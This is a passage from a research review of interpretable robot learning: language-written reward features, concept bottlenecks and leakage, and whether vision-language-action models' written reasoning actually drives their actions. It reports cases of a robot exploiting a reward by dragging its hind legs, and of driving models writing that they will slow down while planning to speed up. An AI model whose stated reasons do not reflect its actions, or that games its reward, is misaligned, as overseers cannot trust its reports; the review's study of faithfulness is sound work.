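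Twelve people then typed their own corrections while working through three five-stage sequences, one each with FLEX, ALGAE and the method that masks a long list. They rated each method on seven-point scales. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for doing the task well (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and leaving other things unchanged (p = 0.047). Of these three ratings, only understanding was significantly higher for FLEX than for the masking method (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could have been due to chance.

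The researchers, not the participants, chose each preference in advance. They showed the ideal path next to the robot's current one, so participants only had to describe the difference. In a real kitchen, people would have to notice the robot's mistakes without seeing the ideal path. The participants also watched the robot in simulation, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically.

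In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka. FLEX had learned the right reward function by the end of each sequence. This is good evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but no participant corrected a physical robot and then watched it respond.

FLEX also discards part of what people tell it, because it uses corrections only to choose features. "Stay even further away from the laptop" won't change the feature's weight, so someone has to demonstrate the larger distance.

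### Names, code and behavior

A readable objective can perform well. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, had language models write an entire reward function in Python from demonstrations, without a description of the task. The models revised the code repeatedly to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to others. With GPT-4o, simulated robots trained on the resulting function earned between 77 and 97 per cent of the reward they earned when trained on the true reward function. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

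Whether a person understands such a function is another matter, because the names are only labels. FLEX's prompt for the Franka arm provides a good example. It shows GPT-4o a sample feature called "distance_to_book", whose code works like this at each step:

**feature = 0.4 − horizontal distance, if the gripper is closer than 0.4; otherwise 0**

In the Franka version, "distance_to_book" is 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so it measures closeness. Someone who saw it with a weight of −1 would expect the robot to move towards books, but the robot would keep away from them. A similarly named feature in the grid world prompt does grow with distance. The Franka version also ignores height, so passing just above the book counts the same as passing high over it.

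The sample code also averages over all matching objects, which nobody could guess from the feature's name. If the gripper is 0.1 from a laptop and no other electronics are on the desk, the feature is 0.3. Adding a phone at the far end of the desk lowers it to 0.15, although the laptop is in just as much danger. With four faraway devices besides the laptop, it would be 0.06. A robot using a feature like this would protect each device less as more devices were added to the desk, unless new demonstrations raised the feature's weight.

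Features can also be correct one by one and still combine badly. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward function that GPT-5 wrote for a simulated two-legged walker. It has three sensible terms, for forward speed, upright posture and height. But it adds them together, and its speed term peaks at 1 metre per second and falls off on both sides. The task's own reward function multiplies posture by speed and doesn't penalize going faster. For an upright walker at the right height, the two formulas give:

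| Behavior | GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | Task's own reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Standing still earns half the maximum reward, and walking too fast earns little more. The researchers used this function as a starting point and refined it with simulated preferences based on the task's own reward function. The walker learned more slowly than it did with a simple hand-written penalty for leaning. Language models do not always write bad rewards, since GPT-5's functions were the best starting point on a set of arm tasks. But the list "speed, posture, height" would look equally good whether the function was good or bad. An engineer could find the fault in the code, but most people who might own a household robot could not.

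Running the robot can expose faults that are hard to see in the code. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones, and still earns a high reward for forward motion. The paper's method trains a robot on each candidate reward function, has a video model describe what the robot does, and uses the description to revise the function.

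When asked for a canter, an earlier method called Eureka scored 0.8 per cent on a measure of correct footfalls. ROOT scored 70.5 per cent with the same language model writing the rewards, but two other earlier methods did about as well as ROOT. People preferred ROOT's movements in 51 to 63 per cent of paired comparisons, and the lower end of that range is close to an even split.

### Unusual preferences

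All these methods rely on a language model to predict what people usually want. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only when those predictions match what the person wants, and the FLEX paper acknowledges that its method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

Telling the model about the unusual preference is not always enough. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) showed ten vision-language models pictures of household scenes and asked what a robot should do next. By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, they chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time on average. Each scene had about seven possible actions, so random guessing would have been wrong only slightly more often. Choosing an action is a different task from editing features, but FLEX also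 needs a model to follow a person's words when they conflict with its defaults.

Suppose someone tells the robot to keep hot coffee away from a wooden bowl because it belonged to their grandmother. ADD can handle this correction because it names the bowl. But GENERALIZE may use only the properties listed in the scene description, and in the FLEX tests the bowl's properties were "bowl", "wooden", "lightweight", "round" and "dishware", none of which means "inherited". GENERALIZE should therefore leave the feature unchanged, but GPT-4o could easily broaden it to all dishware, and the robot would then avoid the saucer it should put the mug on. The word "dishware" in the feature list would reveal the mistake, but the screen in the FLEX study showed participants only the robot's movements.

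## What happens when every decision must pass through named concepts?

A readable list of features tells a person little if the robot can also act on information outside the list. A concept bottleneck removes that possibility. It is a layer of named, human-readable values, and the part of the model that makes the decision receives nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One part of their model, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part, f, predicts the output from the concepts:

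**output = f(g(input))**

One model graded arthritis from knee X-rays based on ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the model's value for bone spurs, and the model recomputes the grade.

Developers can train the two parts separately, so that f learns from the true concept values, or jointly:

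**joint loss = error in the output + λ × error in the concepts**

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts more to suit the task. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard network misclassified 17.5 per cent, a jointly trained bottleneck 19.9 per cent and a separately trained one 24.0 per cent. On the X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut its typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the gain is what an expert who made no mistakes would achieve. When λ was very small, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate.

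The bottleneck also reduced the effect of a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network then misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2 per cent. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

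### A robot that chooses its next skill from concepts

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a bottleneck to choose which skill a real robot arm should perform next, such as opening a microwave. To get the concepts, they gave a language model the task description, the list of skills and the correct sequence, and asked for yes-or-no statements that a camera could verify. They then removed ambiguous, redundant or irrelevant candidates, leaving 11 to 21 concepts per task.

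A VLM, GPT-5.1, judged whether each statement was true in the training images. It labelled only the first of every 50 frames, and the researchers copied its answers to the other 49, so the four tasks together needed VLM labels for only 180 images. A small network learned to predict these answers as values between 0 and 1, so the robot could run without the VLM.

A decision tree then picks the skill. At each branch it compares one concept value with a learned threshold, and after at most seven comparisons it reaches a skill. In one example, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it:

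| | Robot's own value | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Bread inside microwave" | 0.555 | 1.0 |
| Above the threshold of 0.578? | No | Yes |
| Chosen skill | Open microwave | Close microwave |

Changing one number fixed the decision without retraining. But a person who saw only the value 0.555 might have read it as "probably inside" and found nothing wrong. In another task, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29. A person therefore also needs to see the threshold to understand a value.

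Wen and colleagues locate the faulty concept by finding the nearest branch that leads to the correct skill, so someone has to know the correct skill first. They give individual examples of successful corrections but don't report how often changing one concept is enough.

The tree can also receive the concept values from the previous step. This helps in the bread task, where the robot has to close the microwave door after putting the bread in, but take the bread out after heating it and reopening the door. In both cases the bread is in an open microwave, so the current concept values are the same. Adding the previous values raised the score on this task from 35.7 to 84.6 per cent.

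The table gives results with the previous step included. The score is the percentage of the sequence a method completed before its first wrong choice.

| Task | Skills in sequence | VLM chooses directly | Concepts with weighted sums | Concepts with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit and snacks | 9 | 43.1 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| Heat bread | 7 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Pour a cola | 9 | 19.6 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
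| Brew coffee | 11 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 37.1 |

ConceptTree beat the black-box VLM on every task, but the comparison does not show how much a concept bottleneck reduces performance. ConceptTree learned from five expert episodes per task, while the VLM chose skills from a task description. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network trained on the same episodes without concepts. The order of skills was also fixed, so a robot that counted its steps would have scored 100 per cent. The test measured how well each method recognised the current stage from images. It did not measure physical success, because the researchers carried out the correct skill after every wrong choice.

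The tree's advantage over weighted sums is easier to interpret because both used the same concept values. The tree was also easier to read. An average decision took three to six comparisons, while the weighted sums used 16 to 19 values for each skill, though the full coffee tree had about 55 branching points.

### Other agents with bottlenecks

A policy with a bottleneck has to act the same way in any two situations with the same concept values. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to choose concepts automatically. Their algorithm looks for a small set that separates situations in which actions have different long-term results. If ε is the largest difference in an action's value between two situations that the concepts merge, then:

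**reward lost ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²**

Here γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times ε, so it is a reason to keep ε small but rarely predicts the actual loss.

Experiments give a better idea of how much performance is lost. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, performance reached at most 38 out of 100 with two concepts. With three concepts that were 95 per cent accurate, it reached 77. At 85 per cent accuracy, it reached at most 43. In the video game Pong, even 95 per cent accuracy was too low for near-optimal play.

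Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified the planner of a real car, which scores 146 possible paths and picks the best. They replaced the planner's last layer with a bottleneck of up to ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and computed the scores from those. When they tested the car in simulation, measures of its driving changed by less than 1 per cent.

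On a test track, a car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car braked, though the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist although the value for the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious and started the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and picked paths that would have caused a collision. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car, so the fault was visible in the concept value but not in the car's behaviour.

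When the model reported a concept, it was right only 23 per cent of the time on average. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scores depend only on the concept values. But the car drove almost exactly as before despite these errors, so the values very probably also carried information that their names did not describe.

Some bottlenecks start with unnamed concepts. In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go uses numbered concepts. Replacing the active concept with another changed the agent's move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 tests, so the concepts influenced its play, but a person would have to work out what "concept 16" means. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) assigns meanings to unnamed concepts after training a team of simulated fighters. Forcing one concept's value to 0 reduced the team's wins from ten out of ten to none, and forcing it to 1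 reduced them to three. This shows that the concept affects the team's performance, but not that its assigned meaning is correct.

### When a value carries more than its name

Researchers call this hidden information leakage. Suppose a robot's only concept is "mug upright", but it should also make a detour when a laptop is near. A network trained jointly on the concept and the path could learn these values:

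| Mug | Laptop | Value of "mug upright" | Correct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Near | 0.9 | Detour |
| Upright | Far | 0.7 | Straight |
| Tilted | Near | 0.3 | Detour |
| Tilted | Far | 0.1 | Straight |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the concept would find it perfectly accurate. But the exact number also reveals where the laptop is. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, detect this by comparing how much information the learned value and the true concept each carry about the decision. The excess is:

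**leakage = I(learned value; decision) − I(true concept; decision)**

If the four situations are equally common, knowing whether the mug is upright gives 0 bits about the path, while the learned value gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. A learned value can also carry information about another concept, which Parisini and colleagues measure separately.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the laptop is far away and the robot mistakes an upright mug for a tilted one, giving a value of 0.1. A person changes the value to 1. The closest value the robot learned is 0.9, which it associates with a detour, so correcting the tilt may make it steer around a laptop that isn't nearby. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores strongly predicted how well different models responded to corrections.

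There are other ways to detect leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, then checks whether the learned values predict the output better than the true ones do. Its score is 0 if they never do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes an information-theoretic measure, but finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

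A simpler check is to apply corrections to the wrong concepts and see whether accuracy still rises. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing concepts to match their true labels raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent. The same number of edits to the wrong concepts gave no such gain, which is good evidence that the concepts' names matched their effects on the model's predictions. A robot developer could run the same test on a robot's choice of skills.

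Leakage is more likely in ConceptTree because its tree uses exact values instead of true or false, and because the concept network learns partly by predicting the correct skill. With the best tree depth for each setting, giving skill prediction more weight raised the coffee score from 44.0 to 80.4 per cent. In the cola task, heavy weighting lowered the score from about 95 to 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues warn that training on skill prediction can distort the concepts. They did not measure leakage, so the coffee gain could come from better concepts or from values that simply encode the next skill.

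### Stricter and looser bottlenecks

One way to stop leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to true or false. In the mug example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, and the hidden information about the laptop disappears. The robot then chooses the right path only half the time, because it has no information about where the laptop is. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage. The obvious remedy here is to add the concept "laptop near".

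*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that image models whose concepts were rounded to true or false began with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts. Rounding also requires several yes-or-no questions to represent each distance or speed. Raman and colleagues turned the four numbers that describe CartPole into 12 concepts, and Pong needed 228 candidate concepts.

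A looser design gives each concept two lists of numbers, one for when it is true and one for when it is false, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. This often makes the model as accurate as one without a bottleneck, but the extra numbers have no names and can encode almost any information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that such models may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models because they tend to leak more information.

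Developers can also add an unnamed channel that bypasses the concepts, which helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a channel can substantially reduce accuracy. But if the channel also carries the laptop's position, changing "laptop near" from true to false may not change the path. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a person can't cleanly correct a single concept in such a model.

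### The cost of labels and errors

The concepts also need labels, and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using m concepts multiplies the labelling effort by m. *LICORICE* (2024) trains game-playing policies within a fixed labelling budget, and ConceptTree uses a VLM to label the concepts. Labels that take less compute to produce can be poor, however. When Wen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's yes-or-no answers with CLIP's similarity scores, performance fell sharply on every task and the trees became much larger.

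Small errors add up when a decision depends on many concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues use the example of checking a Sudoku board, which is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If a model misjudges each one independently with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is:

**1 − (1 − ε)²⁷**

With an error rate of 1 per cent per concept, the model would reject 24 per cent of valid boards. A tree that uses only four or five concepts per decision is less affected by these errors.

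### Explanations that run beside the decision

It is possible to explain actions through concepts without a bottleneck. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, trained a network to place each game move and a matching explanation close together in one embedding. For each pair, it minimises:

**(distance between move and explanation − y)²**

where y is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the nearest explanation, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance" in the game Connect 4.

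The same explanations helped the agent learn. Whenever the system found a relevant concept, the agent received an extra reward of a size set by the researchers. In Connect 4, it reached a win rate similar to that of an agent without these rewards, using about 200,000 fewer training samples. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, it learned about as quickly as an agent with a hand-written reward function. The Lunar Lander result is less surprising because the researchers had taken the concepts from that function.

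People learned from the explanations too. In a study with 75 people, those who saw the explanations improved more at Connect 4 than those who saw no explanation, only the agent's moves, or a numerical value for each move. In Lunar Lander, with 105 people, full explanations did not clearly improve people's play. Players improved significantly only when the system both left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated messages.

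But the agent never uses these concepts to choose its moves. In Connect 4, the system retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9 per cent of the time, and correcting the explanation would not have changed the move. The studies measured how well people played afterwards, and good advice can improve their play even if it isn't the reason the agent made its move.

### What a bottleneck adds to a readable list

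The list in language-guided abstraction shows which objects the policy can use, but not how it uses them. A bottleneck with a readable rule shows both. In ConceptTree, a person can see that the robot closed the microwave because it judged the bread to be inside, and can work out what it would have done had it judged differently. If leakage is low, they can also correct that judgement and expect the decision to change for the right reason.

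This holds only for decisions that go through the bottleneck. ConceptTree's concepts choose the skill, but separate neural networks move the arm, using camera images and the arm's position. If the robot chose "move the bread to the plate" with a laptop in between, the tree would show why it chose that skill, but not how close the arm would pass to the laptop.

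## When a robot reasons in words, do the words drive its actions?

In a concept bottleneck, the decision depends only on the values of named concepts. In embodied chain-of-thought, a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes text about the scene, the plan and the next movement before it acts, but it can still use the camera image when it chooses the action. The name comes from language models, which often answer better if they write out intermediate steps first. A person can read the text, or trace, as a report before the arm moves, but it explains the movement only if the movement depends on it.

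### From an instruction to a movement

The method dates from *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). Zawalski and colleagues used other models to annotate existing robot demonstrations, put each annotation in front of the matching action, and trained a VLA to produce the whole sequence. For the instruction "put the corn in the pot", a trace looks roughly like this, with invented coordinates:

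| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the corn in the pot |
| Plan | Move to the corn, grasp it, lift it, move to the pot, let go |
| Subtask | The gripper is not holding the corn yet, so move to the corn |
| Movement | The corn is below the gripper, so move down |
| Positions in the image | Gripper (118, 92), corn (121, 140), pot (60, 133) |
| Action | Seven numbers for the arm and gripper |

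The model produces the text first and then the action:

**P(text, action | image, instruction) = P(text | image, instruction) × P(action | text, image, instruction)**

The last factor conditions the action on the image and the instruction as well as the text, so the network can learn to choose the action without using the text. If the text were a bottleneck, the last factor would condition the action on the text alone.

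Reasoning traces raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that required generalisation, such as handling unfamiliar objects, without extra robot demonstrations. Zawalski and colleagues also had people correct the policy in ordinary language. These corrections changed the trace, and the policy continued from the edited text and succeeded more often on difficult tasks. This is evidence that the text had some influence on the arm, but it doesn't show that the arm followed every edit. The researchers cautioned that actions may deviate from the written plan.

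Writing out its reasoning takes a robot time. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured about 5 seconds per action on a single graphics card, too slow for most household tasks. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to ask whether the robot has to write anything.

### Three explanations for the gain

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations for why traces help:

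- Learning to write about objects and movements may improve the network's internal features.
- The text may act as a curriculum. The network can first learn the easy step from "move down" to the matching action, and only later the harder step from the image to the action.
- The extra tokens may simply give the network more computation before it acts.

They trained policies on the same demonstrations and varied only how the text entered the training. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO-90, with 13,500 episodes for each policy. They also tried four of the policies on a real arm, for 444 trials in total.

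| Training | Text at run time | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Text before every action | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Text before some actions and missing from others | None | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Text first, then actions only | None | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Text and actions as separate exercises, mixed together | None | 69.3 | – |
| Text to read but not to write | None | 70.3 | – |
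| 100 to 300 blank tokens | Blank tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | – |

Blank tokens lowered success, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for the small network in these simulations. Giving the network text to read without training it to write any, which tests the curriculum explanation, raised success by only 2.9 points. The explanation with the most support is that learning to write traces gives the network better features. In simulation, a policy that had learned to write them kept 9.0 points of the 9.2-point gain even when it wrote nothing at run time.

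On the real arm, the same kind of policy kept only about 10 of 27 points, while the policy that learned text first kept 19. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO's 90 tasks are so uniform that a network can memorise what the text would contain, while the real tasks vary too much for that. Without text, the real arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When asked to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, the policy that wrote text succeeded in 67 per cent of trials, while the two policies trained on traces but run without text succeeded in 22 and 0 per cent. Both did better than the policy that wrote text at putting a watermelon, another unfamiliar object, on a towel. Each of these tasks had few trials, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results.

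Words can therefore shape what a robot learns even if the robot produces no text for a person to read. A developer could turn the text back on so that people could read it, and in simulation the policy would do about equally well. But equal success with and without the text is not evidence that the text guides the arm.

A gain from extra training targets need not come from language. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict how the camera's view would change, using visual features instead of words. The best policy, with half its training samples devoted to this, succeeded in 98.2 per cent of LIBERO trials, against 96.5 per cent for a policy that used all its samples to learn actions. They did not test text as a target, so the result doesn't show whether words would add anything.

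### What faithfulness requires

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. The gains so far concern functional reasoning. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, an experimenter has to change the text and see what the robot does.

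Suppose a robot carrying a mug writes three steps:

1. The laptop is on the left.
2. Coffee could damage it, so keep clear.
3. Pass on the right.

The experimenter replaces the third step with "Pass on the left" and leaves the image unchanged. If the trace is faithful, the mug should pass on the left. The experimenter can also replace the first step with "The laptop is on the right" and let the model continue. The model should then write "Pass on the left" itself, and the arm should move the mug that way.

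Foutter and colleagues state the condition formally. In simplified form, for any step k:

**P(action | image, step k overwritten) = average of P(action | last step), taken over the later steps the model writes after the edit**

The image appears only on the left of the equation, so once the text is fixed, the image must have no further effect on the action. Taken literally, this is too strict for a working robot, because "Pass on the right" doesn't specify how high to lift the mug. A more practical test lets the robot use the image for such details and checks only whether editing the text changes the action accordingly.

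Checking whether the robot's text and actions agree is much easier, but agreement can't show which caused which. Robot A in the table reads its own text to choose a side, while Robot B chooses a side directly from the image and separately produces text to match.

| Laptop | Text | Robot A passes | Robot B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Pass on the right" (its own) | Right | Right |
| Right | "Pass on the left" (its own) | Left | Left |
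| Left | "Pass on the left" (overwritten) | Left | Right |

Both robots are perfectly consistent in the first two rows, and only the edit distinguishes them, no matter how many similar scenes are tested. Robot B's text still helps predict its movements in familiar scenes, but correcting the text will not change its path.

If a robot's written reasoning determines its action, the two should agree, so a clear mismatch is evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues found such mismatches in driving. When they added a cyclist to a road scene, one model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, and another wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

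### Better driving without better reasons

The same team compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, on 200 scenes. One was trained only on annotated demonstrations, while the other was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each set of reasons fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

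Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when it also improved the model's reasons. But it often reduced that error when the reasons fit the scene neither before nor after training, and even when the annotator preferred the reasons from before training. When the reasons before and after training were similar, error along the road also fell about equally often whether they were good or bad.

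A developer therefore can't use better driving as evidence of better explanations. The comparison doesn't show that the car ignored its text, because nobody overwrote the text. Some groups were also small, since the 200 scenes were divided into several groups.

### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train for consistency directly. They divided each trace into a description of the scene, a reason and a decision, such as "yield" or "turn right". A critic called Pinocchio makes five checks:

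- Does the description fit the image?
- Does the reason follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the reason?
- Does the planned path carry out the decision?
- Does the path fit the reason?

The last check catches a path that technically fits the decision but not the reason for it. To train the critic, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label a large set of traces. On 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a much smaller model, reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent against Gemini's labels.

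During reinforcement learning, a driving model earned a reward for an accurate path and another for each check that Pinocchio predicted it would pass. It trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, and the table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | Path error | Traces that passed all five checks, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7 |
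| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reasons that match an expert's, as judged by a VLM | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points over training for accuracy alone and by 4 points over the VLM judge. Its path error was about 4 per cent higher than with training for accuracy alone. Most of the advantage came from the checks that compare the text with the path. The VLM judge did better on whether the description fitted the image.

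The score measures consistency, so Robot B could get full marks, yet the paper describes these results as gains in faithfulness. Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and the final scores, so training may have taught the model some of Gemini's mistakes.

One of the competing rewards came closer to an intervention test, because it scored a trace by swapping in others. It raised the pass rate only to 43.9 per cent, about the same as training for accuracy alone. But the reward was meant to make the car depend more on its text, and a consistency score can't measure that dependence.

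In a further test, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images, and counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in about five scenes (7.6 per cent) and Alpamayo 1.5 in about three (4.6 per cent), so the 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes.

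Scored separately from its text, the Pinocchio model's path responded to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8 per cent). In about 16 of those 21, the text did not give a matching reason. Although the model was trained to keep its text and actions consistent, in those scenes it seems to have responded to the image by some route other than its text.

### Acting before the text is finished

Duan and colleagues measure dependence on the text by interrupting it. They make the model act after only the first i steps of the trace and compare the result with the action it chooses after the full trace:

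**action faithfulness at step i = ‖action after i steps − action after all steps‖₁**

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences between the two actions' numbers. If the full trace leads to the action (0.3, 0.1) and the plan alone leads to (0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A high score suggests that the remaining steps affect the action, while a score of 0 means that the action was already fixed before the model wrote them.

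In simulation, the later steps did affect the action. However, the score was notably low when the model acted with no trace at all. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model having started from OpenVLA, which never wrote traces. An interrupted trace is also an unusual input, so the model may react to the interruption as well as to the missing content, and the score can't separate the two. The score also ignores direction, so a model that moved the mug the wrong way after reading "Pass on the right" could still score highly.

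*Fast ECoT* aimed to save time by reusing text. In real demonstrations, only 8.4 per cent of the plan changed from one step to the next, so the robot can keep most of it. It can also write the parts of the plan in parallel, basing each on the previous step's text. The fastest version acts without waiting for the new text.

| Method | Success in simulation, in per cent | Time per action in simulation |
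|---|---|---|
| Full trace before each action | 70.3 | 5.0 seconds |
| Parts written in parallel | 80.0 | 2.2 seconds |
| Action doesn't wait for the text | 77.5 | 0.7 seconds |

The fastest version generally had the lowest faithfulness score, yet it succeeded more often than the original. It also did best on a real arm, with 70 per cent against 64. The delay is a drawback for someone reading along, because the text on the screen may describe a moment that has passed, and the robot may have chosen its current action with an older version of the text as input.

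### Choosing actions that fit the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use "faithfulness" in a different sense. They call a reasoning trace faithful if the physical outcome matches the plan, whatever caused the action. They want to prevent cases where a robot writes "pick up the soup" and then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, their policy's plans were correct every time in one set of experiments, and most failures came from the movements.

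Their method, SEAL, corrects this while the robot works. After the policy writes the next part of its plan, it proposes ten sequences of actions. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted image matches the plan.

If each proposal has a probability p of fitting the plan, and the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of ten fits is:

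**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

With p = 0.2, this is 0.89, so a policy that is usually wrong can still do well, but checking doesn't help if p = 0. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly when something blocks the camera's view or the outcome depends on fine contact between the gripper and an object.

SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on familiar tasks. It beat the other methods by up to 15 per cent when the robot had to combine familiar skills in new ways. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, its success rate fell to 45 per cent, still more than 17 points ahead of the next best method. All these tests were run in simulation, where the checker could use an exact copy of the scene to predict outcomes. A household robot would need a learned model of its surroundings instead.

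The check makes the text influence the robot's actions, which the policy alone may not do. If a person changed "soup" to "butter" in the text, SEAL should reject every sequence that ends with soup in the gripper. But SEAL checks only the outcome. If the text said to put the mug on the far side of the desk, SEAL would accept a sequence whether the arm went around the laptop or over it.

### Correcting the text as the robot writes

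Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, asked what happens if a robot's text becomes more accurate. They call text correctable if a system can detect and repair errors in it, and actionable if the repairs change the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. They tested both properties in Alpamayo 1.5 and in DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm.

Their system, TRUST, uses a separate model that reads the image and the text so far and estimates whether the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the next token:

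**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (score − average score))**

A token's score is the predicted log-odds that the trace will be correct if the model writes that token next, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a car's model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3, and the score for "yellow" is 0.2 higher. With β = 15, the value used for driving, the correction multiplies the odds of "yellow" by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability to 0.90. The policy itself stays the same, so any change in behaviour must start with the text.

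In driving, Claude Opus 5 judged 75.9 per cent of traces correct before the change and 90.0 per cent after. A second judge, rating 100 scenes, found a smaller rise, from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent. The car's behaviour changed too. In one scene it was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow, but its text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight on. With corrected text, the car slowed down, and the error in its path fell from 8.8 to 2.0 metres.

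Over 300 difficult scenes in a simulator, collisions fell from 46 to 32. The researchers picked the scenes where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the right path, so a second run would probably have looked somewhat better by chance. Over all 888 scenes, collisions fell only from 144 to 136. That drop was not statistically significant, although the car stayed significantly closer to the right path.

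The evidence on braking is more direct. In the difficult scenes, TRUST more than doubled the number of statements about slowing down or stopping, and the total loss of speed after these statements nearly tripled, so the additional statements came with additional braking.

With the robot arm, however, more accurate statements did not lead to more successes. TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and of its statements about what to do next from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. But over 1,509 simulated episodes, task success went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

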